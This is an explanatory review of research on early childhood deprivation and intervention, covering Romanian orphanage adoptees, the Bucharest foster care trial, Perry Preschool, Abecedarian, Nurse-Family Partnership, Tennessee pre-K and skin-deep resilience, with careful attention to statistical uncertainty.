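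Most of the Romanian children had lived in filthy conditions with too little food, hardly any individual attention and little to look at or play with. They reached Britain aged between two weeks and 43 months. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*, a paper on attention problems in the same group, describes extreme stunting and developmental delay on arrival, and substantial catch-up by age six in many of the children. Their new families were mostly well off and supportive, and only one adoption broke down. The deprivation therefore had a clear end. In most studies of adversity, a bad start is followed by a bad childhood, so researchers cannot tell which did the harm.

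Several facts count against the possibility that the children who stayed longest were those with disabilities whom nobody wanted to adopt. In *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, Kumsta, Marzi and colleagues (2016) put the average age of entry at about ten days, before most disabilities would have been obvious. How long a child stayed depended largely on the child's age when the regime fell. Children with long and short stays did not differ significantly in birth weight or in the few genetic markers the researchers checked. By some estimates, infections killed 40 per cent of the children in these institutions each winter, so those who survived a long stay may have been unusually hardy, which would hide some of the damage.

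### The line at six months

The researchers divided the Romanian children into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent longer. In *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence*, Humphreys, Miron and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier report on these children at age 11, when 92 per cent of those adopted by six months were doing well in at least six of seven areas, compared with 50 per cent of those adopted later. Extra time beyond six months seemed to make no difference, since children who had stayed for two years or more were no more likely to be impaired at 11 than those who had stayed for between six months and two years.

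The short-stay group's results are a little less reassuring because 21 of its 67 children had never lived in an institution and came straight from a family home. In their late teens and early twenties, 23 per cent of the group used mental health services to a significant extent, compared with 10 per cent of the British adoptees. The difference could be due to chance, but by adulthood there were only 50 people in one group and 39 in the other, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of a short stay.

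### Problems that lasted, faded or came late

Three kinds of problem were more common in the long-stay group at age six and remained so in their twenties. One was inattention and overactivity. Another was disinhibited social engagement, in which a child is too friendly with strangers and intrudes on them without noticing the usual limits. The third was a set of autism symptoms, mainly difficulty with communication and obsessive interests. Rutter's team at first called these symptoms "quasi-autism" because they expected them to fade.

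At ages 6 and 11, an IQ below 80 was far more common among the long-stay children than among the British adoptees, but by young adulthood it was about equally common in both groups.

Emotional problems took the opposite course. The groups were practically identical at age six, but by their early twenties the long-stay adoptees were three to four times as likely as the others to have problems such as low mood, worry and social anxiety. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces part of this increase to the earlier difficulties. Children with more of the early problems were more likely to be out of work and to have poor friendships as they entered adulthood, and both were associated with depression and anxiety.

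| Young adults | British adoptees | Under 6 months | Over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualifications beyond the exams taken at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Significant use of mental health services, ages 15 to 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues concluded that the lasting effects seemed "insusceptible to years of nurturance and support".

### Brain scans and the latest follow-up

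In *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) found that the adoptees' brains also differed in structure more than twenty years later, despite the good homes in between. According to the review *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, these differences partly explained the adoptees' lower IQs and greater attention problems. Their average IQ could still be lower even though few of them now scored below 80.

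*A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* found that several tracts of white matter, the wiring that connects different parts of the brain, were smaller in the deprived adoptees than in the others, but measures of how the fibres were organised showed no difference. The fibres may have recovered, or deprivation may never have affected their organisation. Nobody scanned these children before adoption, so the adult scans are not enough to establish which.

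The most recent paper gives more reason for hope about treatment. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, looked at which Romanian adoptees had received psychological therapy or special help at school by age 11. Adoptees who received this help tended to improve more by about age 23 in autism symptoms, attention, behaviour with strangers and IQ, but their adult mental health was no better than that of the other adoptees.

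Part of this improvement may be a statistical artefact. The children with the worst symptoms at 11 got the most help, and people measured at their worst tend to score better next time even without help. Children who had been through more bullying, family upsets and maternal distress also showed greater improvement in autism and attention symptoms, until the researchers adjusted for professional help and background. Such experiences are unlikely to reduce symptoms, so this result also suggests an artefact. However, the link between professional help and improvement also appeared among children who all had relatively severe autism symptoms at 11, so it may not be entirely an artefact. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the help caused the improvement.

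### The Bucharest trial

Adoption studies cannot rule out selection bias, because prospective parents or staff may have picked the most promising children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, avoided this problem by assigning children at random. The researchers screened 187 young children in the city's six institutions, excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, and drew the names of the remaining 136 from a hat. Half went to foster families and half stayed in "care as usual". The children were about 22 months old on average. The researchers also recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

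Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest, so the team recruited 56 families itself. Social workers helped the foster parents understand the child's behaviour and encouraged them to commit to the child. Leaving randomly chosen children in institutions raises ethical questions. The researchers defended the study partly on the grounds that they never blocked a placement. Child protection authorities made every later decision, and by age 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had moved into a family.

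King and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, pooled 7,088 scores collected from 130 of the children when they were between 30 months and 18 years old. They compared the children by the group they were originally assigned to, regardless of where they were living when assessed. The effects below are in standard deviations, and all favour foster care.

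| Outcome | Effect of foster care |
|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder (not seeking or accepting comfort) | 0.61 |
| IQ | 0.39 |
| Disinhibited behaviour with strangers | 0.35 |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 |
| Anxiety and depression | 0.22 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Electrical activity of the brain | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Attention and hyperactivity | 0.05 (not significant) |

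Most of these benefits stayed about the same size as the children grew up. However, the benefit for aggression appeared only in adolescence, and the benefit for reactive attachment disorder was largest when the children were young. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) found that the gain in intelligence was still present at age 18 (*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*).

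Some estimates of the benefits of foster care may be too low, because most of the usual-care group eventually got families too, and 57 per cent of the foster children had left their original foster family by late adolescence. Foster mothers rated the symptoms of the children they were bringing up, while staff rated those still in institutions, so some of the difference in symptoms could come from who did the rating, and the estimated benefit may be too high. This problem does not affect the IQ tests. Foster care in Bucharest barely reduced attention problems, which also persisted among the adoptees in Britain, so they are the best candidate for damage that a good home does not repair.

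A benefit is not a full recovery. At 12, average IQ was 70 in the usual-care group, 79 in the foster group and 98 among children who had never lived in an institution. Foster care had closed about a third of the gap. Humphreys, Miron and colleagues also counted how many children were doing well in at least six of seven areas, which included school, friends, health and risky behaviour:

| | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
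|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| Girls | 32% | 68% | 92% |
| All | 23% (11 of 48) | 56% (28 of 50) | 82% (40 of 49) |

On this measure, foster care closed more than half of the gap, mainly through better schoolwork and friendships. It had no visible effect on impairment due to mental health symptoms. About half of each institutional group reached the standard in that area, compared with 92 per cent of the other children.

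### Callous-unemotional traits

The Bucharest researchers also studied callous-unemotional traits, which are low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others. In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) measured these traits at about age 12 in 95 children from the trial and 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children from the trial had higher scores on average.

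Boys assigned to foster care had significantly lower scores than boys assigned to usual care. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) report in their review, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, that the effect was weaker in girls and that the groups' average scores did not differ significantly when both sexes were combined. However, the usual-care children were 7.2 times as likely to pass a cut-off for very high scores, which the review describes as two standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, only two or three children in 95 would score that high, so the ratio is probably based on a few cases.

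The result for boys is also uncertain. If about half of the 95 were boys, each group had roughly two dozen of them. Like the sex differences on Kauai, the finding may not hold up in a new sample, and nobody has repeated this trial. The weaker result for girls does not show that their care made no difference to them.

When the children were three and a half, researchers observed them with their caregivers. The boys whose caregivers responded more readily to their distress had fewer callous traits at 12, and this responsiveness accounted for part of the effect of foster care, while warmth did not. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* sums up the finding as a matter of sensitivity to a child's distress. A boy who is comforted when he is hurt might plausibly learn that other people's hurts matter. However, only placement in foster care was random, and a boy who shows his distress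 openly is easier to comfort than one who has stopped seeking comfort, so the boys' own behavior may have influenced how responsive their caregivers were.

The British study gives less support to a simple link between deprivation and callousness. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, used questionnaires from 135 parents and 117 of the young people at about age 15. Those in the top fifth for callous traits had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest (P = 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve). Pasalich and colleagues report that, among adoptees with long stays, parents gave higher callousness scores to those who also had lasting problems such as autism symptoms or disinhibited behaviour. The young people's own answers showed no such difference. Some of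 what parents rated as callousness may have been difficulty in reading other people.

Of the 22 adolescents whose parents rated them high on lack of concern for others and who had a full psychiatric assessment, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a pattern of serious rule-breaking or aggression. Good behaviour therefore doesn't reliably show that a child cares about others, at least in this unusual group.

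### Expected experience

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist William Greenough and his colleagues distinguished two ways in which experience affects the brain. Their distinction offers one explanation of why a year in an institution does more lasting harm than many years of poverty. Some learning depends on what happens to a particular person, such as which language they hear or whether they take up the violin. Other development relies on experience that almost every member of the species has always had, which researchers call expected experience. For example, light has always reached infants' eyes, so humans did not evolve a visual system that could develop without it. A baby born with dense cataracts can therefore be left with poor sight if surgeons remove them too late.

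An adult's response to a baby's cry may be an input of the same kind. King and colleagues write that infants need nurturance and stimulation as well as food, shelter and safety. If so, development could withstand large differences between ordinary families and still fail badly when a child has no family. The adaptive systems that Masten describes would need these inputs before they could protect a child.

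The Romanian evidence fits this idea but does not prove it, because the institutions lacked nearly everything. The children were hungry as well as neglected, and malnutrition can itself harm a growing brain. According to the undernourishment review, a child can catch up completely in height without recovering in other ways, so normal growth does not rule out earlier damage from hunger. Foster care in Bucharest changed a child's meals, conversation, play and company all at the same time. Random assignment therefore shows that foster care as a whole helped, but not which of these changes was responsible.

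The effect of timing is just as hard to isolate. If expected experience has to arrive by a certain age, a year of neglect from birth should do more harm than a year at age four. The British study cannot test this, as King's College London's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* acknowledges. Nearly all the children entered institutions in their first weeks of life, so those deprived longest were also the oldest when they left. Separating the effects of duration and age would require studying children who entered later.

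### A threshold or a gradient

The effect of care could have a threshold, so that a child who gets enough develops normally and more makes little difference. Or it could be gradual, so that every improvement in care, and every month less of neglect, brings some further benefit.

| Outcome | Link with time in an institution or age at leaving it | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall functioning at 11, British study | Large drop after six months, then level | Threshold |
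| Overall functioning at 12, Bucharest | The longer the stay, the worse the odds | Gradient |
| IQ, Bucharest | Higher with earlier placement | Gradient |
| Physical growth, Bucharest | No clear link with age at placement | Neither |
| Callous-unemotional traits, British study | No significant link | Neither |

The first two rows conflict. All the Bucharest foster children moved to their new families between about 7 and 33 months, the range in which the British researchers found that extra time in an institution made no difference. A Greek study of 52 adolescents adopted from a babies' home in Athens supports the Bucharest result, since those who had stayed beyond the age of two did significantly worse. The children in the British study had come from harsher institutions, where six months may have been enough to cause most of the harm, and the study measured different problems. Small samples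 could also explain the conflict.

Humphreys, Miron and colleagues suggest a turning point at around 18 to 24 months. Of the foster children placed by 20 months, 79 per cent (11 of 14) were doing well at age 12, compared with 46 per cent (16 of 35) of those placed later. But a steady decline with age at placement would give much the same figures. If the chance of doing well fell in a straight line, from 90 per cent for a child placed at 6 months to 30 per cent for one placed at 33 months, and placements were evenly spread, the average would be 74 per cent for children placed before 20 months and 44 per cent for the rest.

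The advantage of early placement also shrank with age. King and colleagues found a clear advantage in early childhood, but by age 16 it was too small to distinguish from chance for mental health or for the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. Staying with the same foster family mattered more by then. Children who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure and had fewer psychological symptoms than those who had moved. This may have been because foster parents gave up on the more difficult children, although those who later moved had looked much like the others at the start of the trial. If the moves themselves did harm, children need stable care as well as early removal from institutions.

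### Those who did well after long deprivation

Of the 72 long-stay adoptees whom Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reached in adulthood, 15 (21 per cent) had none of the measured problems at any age. This is a strict standard, because it covers several kinds of problem at four ages. Another 18 (25 per cent) had at least one problem at every assessment, and the remaining 39 had problems at some ages but not others. In the long-stay group, 68 per cent described a good relationship with their adoptive parents, compared with 50 per cent of the British adoptees, though the difference could be due to chance.

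Some of the Bucharest children also did well after a long time in institutions, including 11 of the 48 in usual care and 16 of the 35 who joined their foster families after 20 months. They had still been harmed. Among all the children who had lived in institutions, those doing well at 12 had an average IQ of 79, higher than the 71 of those who were struggling but well below the 98 of children who had never lived in one. Those doing well also reacted more strongly to stress. Their blood pressure rose more than that of the struggling children when they had to give a speech or do sums in front of others.

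Nobody yet knows why these children did well. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues mention early evidence that genes matter, as do chemical changes that affect how genes work. A nurse may also have had favourites and given them a little more than the other children received. All fifteen problem-free adoptees had a complete change of home before the age of four, which most neglected children never get. Their cases show that a child can recover from a terrible start, but not how the same children would have developed without adoption.

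## Trials that supply support on purpose

Most programmes for poor families provide more support than a mentor, who adds only a few hours a month, but less than foster care in Bucharest, which changed a child's whole upbringing. The child stays at home, and teachers or nurses add to what the parents already do. To find out whether this support causes later success, researchers have compared children in several such programmes with a control group and followed some of them for decades.

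### Perry Preschool

The Perry Preschool Project began in 1962 in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and studied 123 poor Black children, nearly all with IQs between 70 and 85. *Understanding the Mechanisms Through Which an Influential Early Childhood Program Boosted Adult Outcomes* (Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev, 2013) describes the programme given to 58 of them. They attended preschool for two and a half hours every weekday, usually for two years from the age of three. They planned activities, carried them out and reviewed them, and teachers helped them cooperate and settle arguments. A teacher also visited each mother for an hour and a half a week. The other 65 children had only yearly tests, and the area had no other preschool for them.

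Staff assigned places only partly by chance. They ranked the children by IQ, put odd and even ranks into separate groups, swapped some children to balance sex and social class, and tossed a coin to choose which group would attend. Younger siblings joined the same group as older ones. Staff then moved some children whose mothers had jobs into the control group, because those mothers could not be at home for the visits. According to García, Heckman and Ronda (2021), in *The Lasting Effects of Early Childhood Education*, 31 per cent of the control mothers were working when the study began, compared with 9 per cent of the programme mothers. A job brings in money but takes up time, so this difference could have biased the results in either direction.

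By age 19, 67 per cent of the programme group and 49 per cent of the control group had graduated from high school, according to *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (2013). If we treat assignment to the groups as a simple lottery, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this 18-point gain is about 1 to 35 points.

In *Dealing with imperfect randomization*, Heckman, Pinto and Shaikh (2024) reanalysed the results under the least favourable assumption about which mothers the staff had moved. They also corrected for testing several related outcomes at once. The p-values below include both corrections. A small p-value means that a programme with no effect would seldom produce a result this strong.

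| Outcome | Control | Programme | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men: graduated from high school by 19 | 51% | 48% | 0.72 |
| Men: employed at 40 | 50% | 70% | 0.15 |
| Men: average adult arrests by 40 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 0.12 |
| Men: average charges for crimes with victims by 40 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Women: graduated from high school by 19 | 23% | 84% | 0.02 |
| Women: employed at 19 | 15% | 44% | 0.09 |
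| Women: employed at 40 | 82% | 84% | 0.57 |
| Women: average criminal charges by 40 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 |

These graduation figures imply somewhat lower overall rates than 49 and 67 per cent. All of the gain in schooling was among girls. For men, the reduction in arrests has an effect size of 0.37, but a rough confidence interval runs from 8.9 fewer arrests to 0.4 more. At 27, men in the programme earned about $2,310 a month, compared with $1,430 for men in the control group, in 2006 dollars. The difference has an effect size of 0.61 and a rough confidence interval of $50 to $1,700.

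Heckman and colleagues (2024) counted any corrected p-value up to 0.10 as significant, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. They also corrected within 14 groups of outcomes, such as men's crime or women's schooling, rather than across all outcomes. If the programme did nothing, at most 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 groups on average would contain a significant result. Eight did, although two of those were early gains in IQ. So Perry almost certainly had some effect, but the evidence for any one adult benefit is much weaker. Anderson's *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention* (2008) also corrected for multiple tests and concluded that only girls had benefited. Heckman's team disputes this, but men's results are close enough to the threshold that the choice of method can determine whether they count as significant.

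### Perry participants in midlife and their children

García and colleagues interviewed 102 of the participants at about age 54. Among those with children, 77 per cent of the programme group had graduated from high school, compared with 46 per cent of the control group. The programme parents also had fewer felony arrests and a higher average income during their children's first ten years, about $27,000 a year compared with $18,400. But only 5 per cent of them had finished college, compared with 20 per cent of the control parents. The college gap amounts to roughly six people, as there were about 40 parents in each group. It could not have counted as significant, because the researchers tested only for benefits.

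The parents also reported on 214 children of their own, who were 28 years old on average.

| Participants' children | Control group | Estimated gain, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never suspended from school | 54% | 17 | −1 to 36 |
| Employed | 42% | 26 | 3 to 48 |
| In good health | 85% | 11 | −3 to 25 |
| Never divorced | 89% | 8 | −6 to 21 |

García and colleagues tested 13 outcomes and counted these four as significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Only employment is significant by the ordinary two-sided standard. The children were no more likely to finish college, and any gain in high school graduation was small and uncertain. Parents with better jobs and fewer arrests could plausibly have given their children a better start, but the evidence comes from only 81 parents.

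### Why the IQ gains faded

At age 4, boys in the programme had an average IQ of 95, compared with 83 for boys in the control group. By age 8 the difference had disappeared. About half of the change came from the control boys, who had now started school and whose average had risen by 6 points. The programme boys' average had fallen by about 6.6 points. Girls' scores followed a similar course, though a gap of 5 points remained at age 10, which could be due to chance.

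Other differences lasted longer. At 14 the programme children scored higher on achievement tests, with effect sizes of 0.65 for boys and 0.91 for girls. Heckman and colleagues (2013) think behaviour explains this. In the early school years, the programme children were less aggressive and broke fewer rules, and the girls were more motivated to learn. A child who behaves better may learn more from the same lessons and stay out of trouble later, even with the same IQ. The researchers estimated that better behaviour explained 20 to 60 per cent of the reduction in men's crime, 40 to 60 per cent of the reduction in women's crime, and about a fifth of the gain in men's income at 27.

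These percentages are less secure than the programme's overall effects. Staff assigned children to preschool, not to better behaviour, which might be a marker of some other improvement the researchers did not measure. The analysis also covered only about 59 men and 37 women. Heckman and Karapakula (2019), in *The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife*, point to another route through better homes and closer attachment to parents, both of which the weekly visits may have encouraged. Greater confidence seems a less likely explanation, since *Psychological well-being in midlife following early childhood intervention* notes that the few relevant studies have found little effect of early programmes on self-esteem.

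García and colleagues dispute that the cognitive gains faded, because the programme group did better on tests of reasoning and attention at 54. But these were different tests from the childhood IQ test. More schooling, steadier work and better health may raise people's scores in their fifties, even if the original gain had vanished by age 8.

### Five years of child care in the Abecedarian Project

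The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina started earlier in life and provided far more care. In the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned 111 infants from poor families either to full-time educational child care until they started school or to a control group. Frances Campbell and colleagues reported in 2002 that, by age 21, 36 per cent of the child-care group had attended a four-year college, compared with 14 per cent of the control group. The confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 38 percentage points. Unlike the Perry boys, the child-care group kept a small IQ advantage, about 4 points at age 21.

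According to *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach*, gains in thinking skills, social adjustment and motivation together accounted for all of the Abecedarian effect on years of education. They accounted for 78 per cent of the effect in Perry and 38 per cent in the Chicago Child-Parent Centers, a larger preschool programme. If these estimates are roughly right, the programmes did not all increase schooling in the same way. Lasting gains in thinking skills may need care that starts in infancy and continues for years, but two small trials are not enough evidence to be sure.

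Garcia, Heckman and Ziff (2017), in *Gender Differences in the Benefits of an Influential Early Childhood Program*, found that this kind of programme had more and larger benefits for girls than for boys. They attribute the difference to worse conditions in girls' homes, because fathers supported their families more when the child was a son. If they are right, the same child care did more for children who were getting less at home, as expected of a protective factor in the strict sense.

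### Nurse-Family Partnership

Nurse-Family Partnership, founded by the psychologist David Olds, supports children through their parents. Nurses visit low-income women from their first pregnancy until the child's second birthday. They teach mothers about health and child care, check on their health and refer them to other services. In the programme's Denver trial, nurses made an average of about 7 visits before the birth and 21 after it, according to *Follow-up study on the long-term effectiveness of the home-visiting program "ProKind"*. The number of visits after the birth ranged from none to 71.

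The first trial, in Elmira, New York, produced the best-known results on maltreatment. *Nurse-led home-visitation programme for first-time mothers in reducing maltreatment* (2022) reports on 54 poor, unmarried teenage mothers. By age two, 19 per cent of the 32 control children had suffered verified maltreatment, compared with 4 per cent (one child) of the 22 whose mothers had nurse visits. The confidence interval for this difference runs from −1 to 31 percentage points.

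The longer follow-up gives stronger evidence. After 15 years, mothers in the visited group had an average of 0.29 state-verified reports of abusing or neglecting a child, compared with 0.54 in the control group (p < 0.001). In 2010, John Eckenrode and colleagues reported that 10 per cent of the girls in the visited group had been arrested by age 19, compared with 30 per cent of the control girls (risk ratio 0.33, confidence interval 0.13 to 0.82). They found no comparable effect on boys, which makes the result for girls less convincing, because nobody had a strong reason beforehand to expect an effect only in girls.

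Trials in Memphis and Denver added some evidence that the visits help. In Memphis, children whose families were visited spent fewer days in hospital with injuries or after swallowing something dangerous, which may indicate less maltreatment. In Denver, the visits reduced mothers' smoking during pregnancy, as they had in Elmira.

### Weaker results in England and South Carolina

Olds and his colleagues required other countries to run independent trials before offering the programme to large populations (Olds, 2015). England's trial enrolled more than 1,600 first-time mothers aged 19 or younger. It found no evidence of an effect on any of its four main outcomes, which included birth weight and smoking late in pregnancy (Harron, 2025, *Effects of the Family Nurse Partnership on all eligible mothers*).

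Researchers then used official records to follow the English children to age 7. The visits had not reduced maltreatment, but Robling (2021) reports that, after allowing for month of birth, visited children were better prepared for school and read better than control children. Their odds of reaching the expected reading standard were 1.26 times as high (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.57). If 60 per cent of control children reached the standard, for example, about 65 per cent of visited children would. Writing improved only in some groups, such as boys and the children of younger mothers.

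The South Carolina trial was larger still, with 5,670 pregnant women who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Effect of an Intensive Nurse Home Visiting Program on Adverse Birth Outcomes* (McConnell, Rokicki and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 27 per cent of women in the visited group had at least one problem such as premature birth or low birth weight, compared with 26 per cent in the control group. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 2.1 percentage points lower to 3.1 higher, which rules out a large benefit.

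Better ordinary services in South Carolina and England may explain part of the contrast with Elmira, because a nurse adds less when mothers already get some of the same help elsewhere. *Home Visits and the Use of Routine and Emergency Postpartum Care* reports that Medicaid covered up to two home visits after the birth for control mothers in South Carolina. England offers every mother free maternity care and visits from a health visitor. Women in Elmira in the late 1970s had fewer services available.

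The trials also measured different things in different families. South Carolina's birth results cannot contradict Elmira's results on maltreatment, because a programme might improve how a mother treats her toddler without changing birth weight. The English trial challenges the Elmira results more directly, since its researchers did look for maltreatment. Nurses might report abuse that would otherwise stay hidden, making the programme look worse in official records, but that could also have happened in Elmira, where the visited families still had fewer reports.

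Cardiff University's *Specialist home visiting improves school readiness and learning* calls for more research into why the programme achieved some aims and missed others, including how its delivery in Britain differed from the American original. Chance is probably also part of the reason. In a small trial, an effect usually has to appear large to reach statistical significance, so the first impressive result from a new programme tends to be an overestimate.

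### Tennessee's preschool trial

Preschool can also fail to produce lasting gains. Tennessee offers four-year-olds from low-income families a free year of pre-kindergarten, for five and a half hours a day. Where too many families applied, researchers assigned places at random and followed 2,990 children. At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who attended were ahead of those who did not on achievement tests. By the end of kindergarten, the two groups had similar scores.

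Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a statewide pre-kindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior*, found that the control group later overtook the children assigned to attend, who had lower test scores from third to sixth grade, with the largest gap in sixth grade. The pre-kindergarten group also had more disciplinary offences, worse attendance and more need for special education.

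About a third of the comparison group had gone to another preschool, such as the federal Head Start programme, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. This could hide a benefit, but it can't easily explain harm. Suppose that the state programme raises scores by *p* and the alternatives raise them by *q*. If everyone in the first group attends, the difference between the groups is

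*p* − *q*/3

which is negative only if *q* is more than three times *p*. Either the alternatives were far better than the state programme, or the state programme had no lasting benefit or did some harm.

Low-performing schools might explain why the early gains disappeared, but not why children who had attended pre-kindergarten fell behind children in similar schools who hadn't. *A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* notes that children in both groups often attended low-performing schools and lagged behind national norms.

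Nobody yet knows how the Tennessee children will fare as adults, and Perry showed that test scores can fail to predict later benefits. But if better behaviour carried Perry's effects into adulthood, it is not obvious how Tennessee's children, whose behaviour at school was worse, would benefit in a similar way. They also had more hours of class each day than the Perry children, so classroom time cannot explain Perry's benefits. Perry had weekly home visits, and its control children had no other preschool to attend.

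### Children who did well without the programme

Teachers and nurses can deliberately provide some useful support, but the gains are usually modest and depend on what a family would have had otherwise. Many children in the control groups also did well. In the Elmira trial, seven in ten control girls had not been arrested by age 19, and about four in five children in the poorest control families had no verified maltreatment by age two. In the Perry trial, half of the control men and 82 per cent of the control women had a job at 40.

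Even a perfect trial cannot identify which children needed the help, because each child either gets the programme or does not. It can only set limits on how many did. Perry's graduation rates of 49 and 67 per cent fit either of these extremes, or anything in between:

| Of every 100 children | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|
| Would graduate with or without preschool | 49 | 16 |
| Would graduate only with preschool | 18 | 51 |
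| Would graduate only without preschool | 0 | 33 |
| Would not graduate either way | 33 | 0 |

The second extreme is hard to believe, since preschool would have to stop a third of the children from graduating. If it harmed nobody, the first column is right, which means that about half of the children would have finished school without the programme and another third needed something it did not provide. The proportions were very different for girls, only 23 per cent of whom graduated without it.

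## Health and emotional costs behind outward success

The preschool and nurse-visiting trials mostly recorded whether people graduated, found work and stayed out of trouble. Someone can do all of this and still be unhealthy or unhappy. Skin-deep resilience is outward success after adversity combined with worse physical health. Researchers have reported it mainly in young Black Americans from poor families.

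Adults who grew up poor and did well may be less healthy than those who grew up in comfort simply because poverty harmed their bodies and a good job did not repair the damage. The skin-deep hypothesis goes further. It predicts that, among people who grew up equally poor, those who succeed will be less healthy than those who do not, which would mean that success, or the effort behind it, harms their health.

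### Competent pupils in rural Georgia

*Is Resilience Only Skin Deep?* (Brody, Yu and colleagues, 2013) followed 489 Black children from nine rural counties in Georgia. Their parents worked an average of 39 hours a week, yet nearly half the families were below the poverty line. When the children were 11, 12 and 13, teachers rated their self-control, schoolwork and social skills. The researchers also counted six signs of family disadvantage, such as poverty or an unemployed parent.

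At 19, the participants reported their depressive symptoms, conduct problems and substance use. The researchers also measured their allostatic load, the wear and tear on the body from repeatedly adjusting to stress. Each person's score was the number of measures, out of six, on which they fell in the highest-risk quarter of the sample: systolic and diastolic blood pressure, body mass index (weight relative to height), and the stress hormones cortisol, adrenaline and noradrenaline in urine collected overnight.

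The published slopes give the predicted difference at 19 between a pupil whom teachers had rated highly and one they had rated poorly (one standard deviation above and below average):

| Highly rated pupil compared with poorly rated pupil | Less disadvantaged family | More disadvantaged family |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (0 to 60) | 1.6 fewer (not significant) | 4.7 fewer |
| Allostatic load (0 to 6) | 0.26 lower (not significant) | 0.37 higher |

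In the more disadvantaged families, competent children grew up to have better mood but higher allostatic load, a measure of the physical strain caused by chronic stress. The difference in mood was larger, at 0.53 standard deviations compared with 0.30 for allostatic load. The interaction between competence and disadvantage explained only 1.5 per cent of the variance in allostatic load.

This way of scoring allostatic load cannot show how many people are unwell. A quarter of the sample falls in the top quarter on each of the six measures, so the average score will be about 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 whether the group is healthy or ill. The score also had almost no correlation (0.04) with how healthy the participants felt. The damage may not yet have caused noticeable symptoms at 19, or the score may miss much of what matters for health.

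### Self-control and older-looking cells

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Self-control forecasts better psychosocial outcomes but faster epigenetic aging in low-SES youth*, studied a second group of 292 Black teenagers in rural Georgia. The teenagers and their caregivers rated the teenagers' self-control each year from age 17 to 19, and the researchers took blood at age 22 to measure epigenetic ageing.

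Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA and help control which genes are active. Their pattern changes fairly regularly with age, so researchers can estimate a person's age from the tags at selected sites, a method they call an epigenetic clock. If the estimate is higher than the person's real age, the cells appear to be ageing fast. Miller and colleagues used Horvath's clock, which covers 353 sites, and Hannum's, which covers 71.

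Among the more disadvantaged participants, the cells of those with high self-control looked 1.5 years older on Hannum's epigenetic clock, and 2.3 years older on Horvath's, than the cells of those with low self-control. Those with high self-control were also less depressed and less aggressive, and used fewer drugs. Among the less disadvantaged, the cells of those with high self-control looked younger, by 2.1 years on Hannum's clock and 0.3 on Horvath's. At the level of disadvantage typical of this sample, self-control made no difference to epigenetic age.

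The two clocks give considerably different estimates of the size of the effect. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a fast clock in a young person might reflect early maturity rather than wear, though they think this unlikely. They took only one blood sample from each person, so they could not check whether the cells already looked older before adolescence.

### College degrees and metabolic syndrome

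Metabolic syndrome is closer to illness than either of these measures. A person has it if they have at least three of five warning signs: high blood pressure, a large waist, high blood sugar, high triglycerides (a blood fat) and low HDL, the "good" cholesterol. It raises the risk of diabetes, heart attack and stroke.

*College completion predicts lower depression but higher metabolic syndrome among disadvantaged minorities* (Gaydosh, Schorpp and colleagues, 2018) examined depression and metabolic syndrome in 10,786 Americans aged 24 to 32 from a nationally representative study. It measured disadvantage in adolescence with 22 indicators covering home, neighbourhood and school. Graduates had fewer depressive symptoms than non-graduates in every racial group. White graduates also had 37 per cent lower odds of metabolic syndrome than white non-graduates, regardless of how disadvantaged they had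 been.

Black and Hispanic graduates from better-off backgrounds were healthier than non-graduates too, but this advantage shrank and eventually reversed as disadvantage increased. For a Black adult whose disadvantage was two standard deviations above average, the predicted risk of metabolic syndrome was 43 per cent with a degree and 34 per cent without one.

Those two figures depend heavily on a fitted curve, because only a fifth of the Black participants had a degree and probably few of the graduates came from the most deprived homes. The evidence for a racial difference is also weaker than the separate results suggest. When Gaydosh and colleagues directly compared the pattern in White participants with the pattern in the others, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.10).

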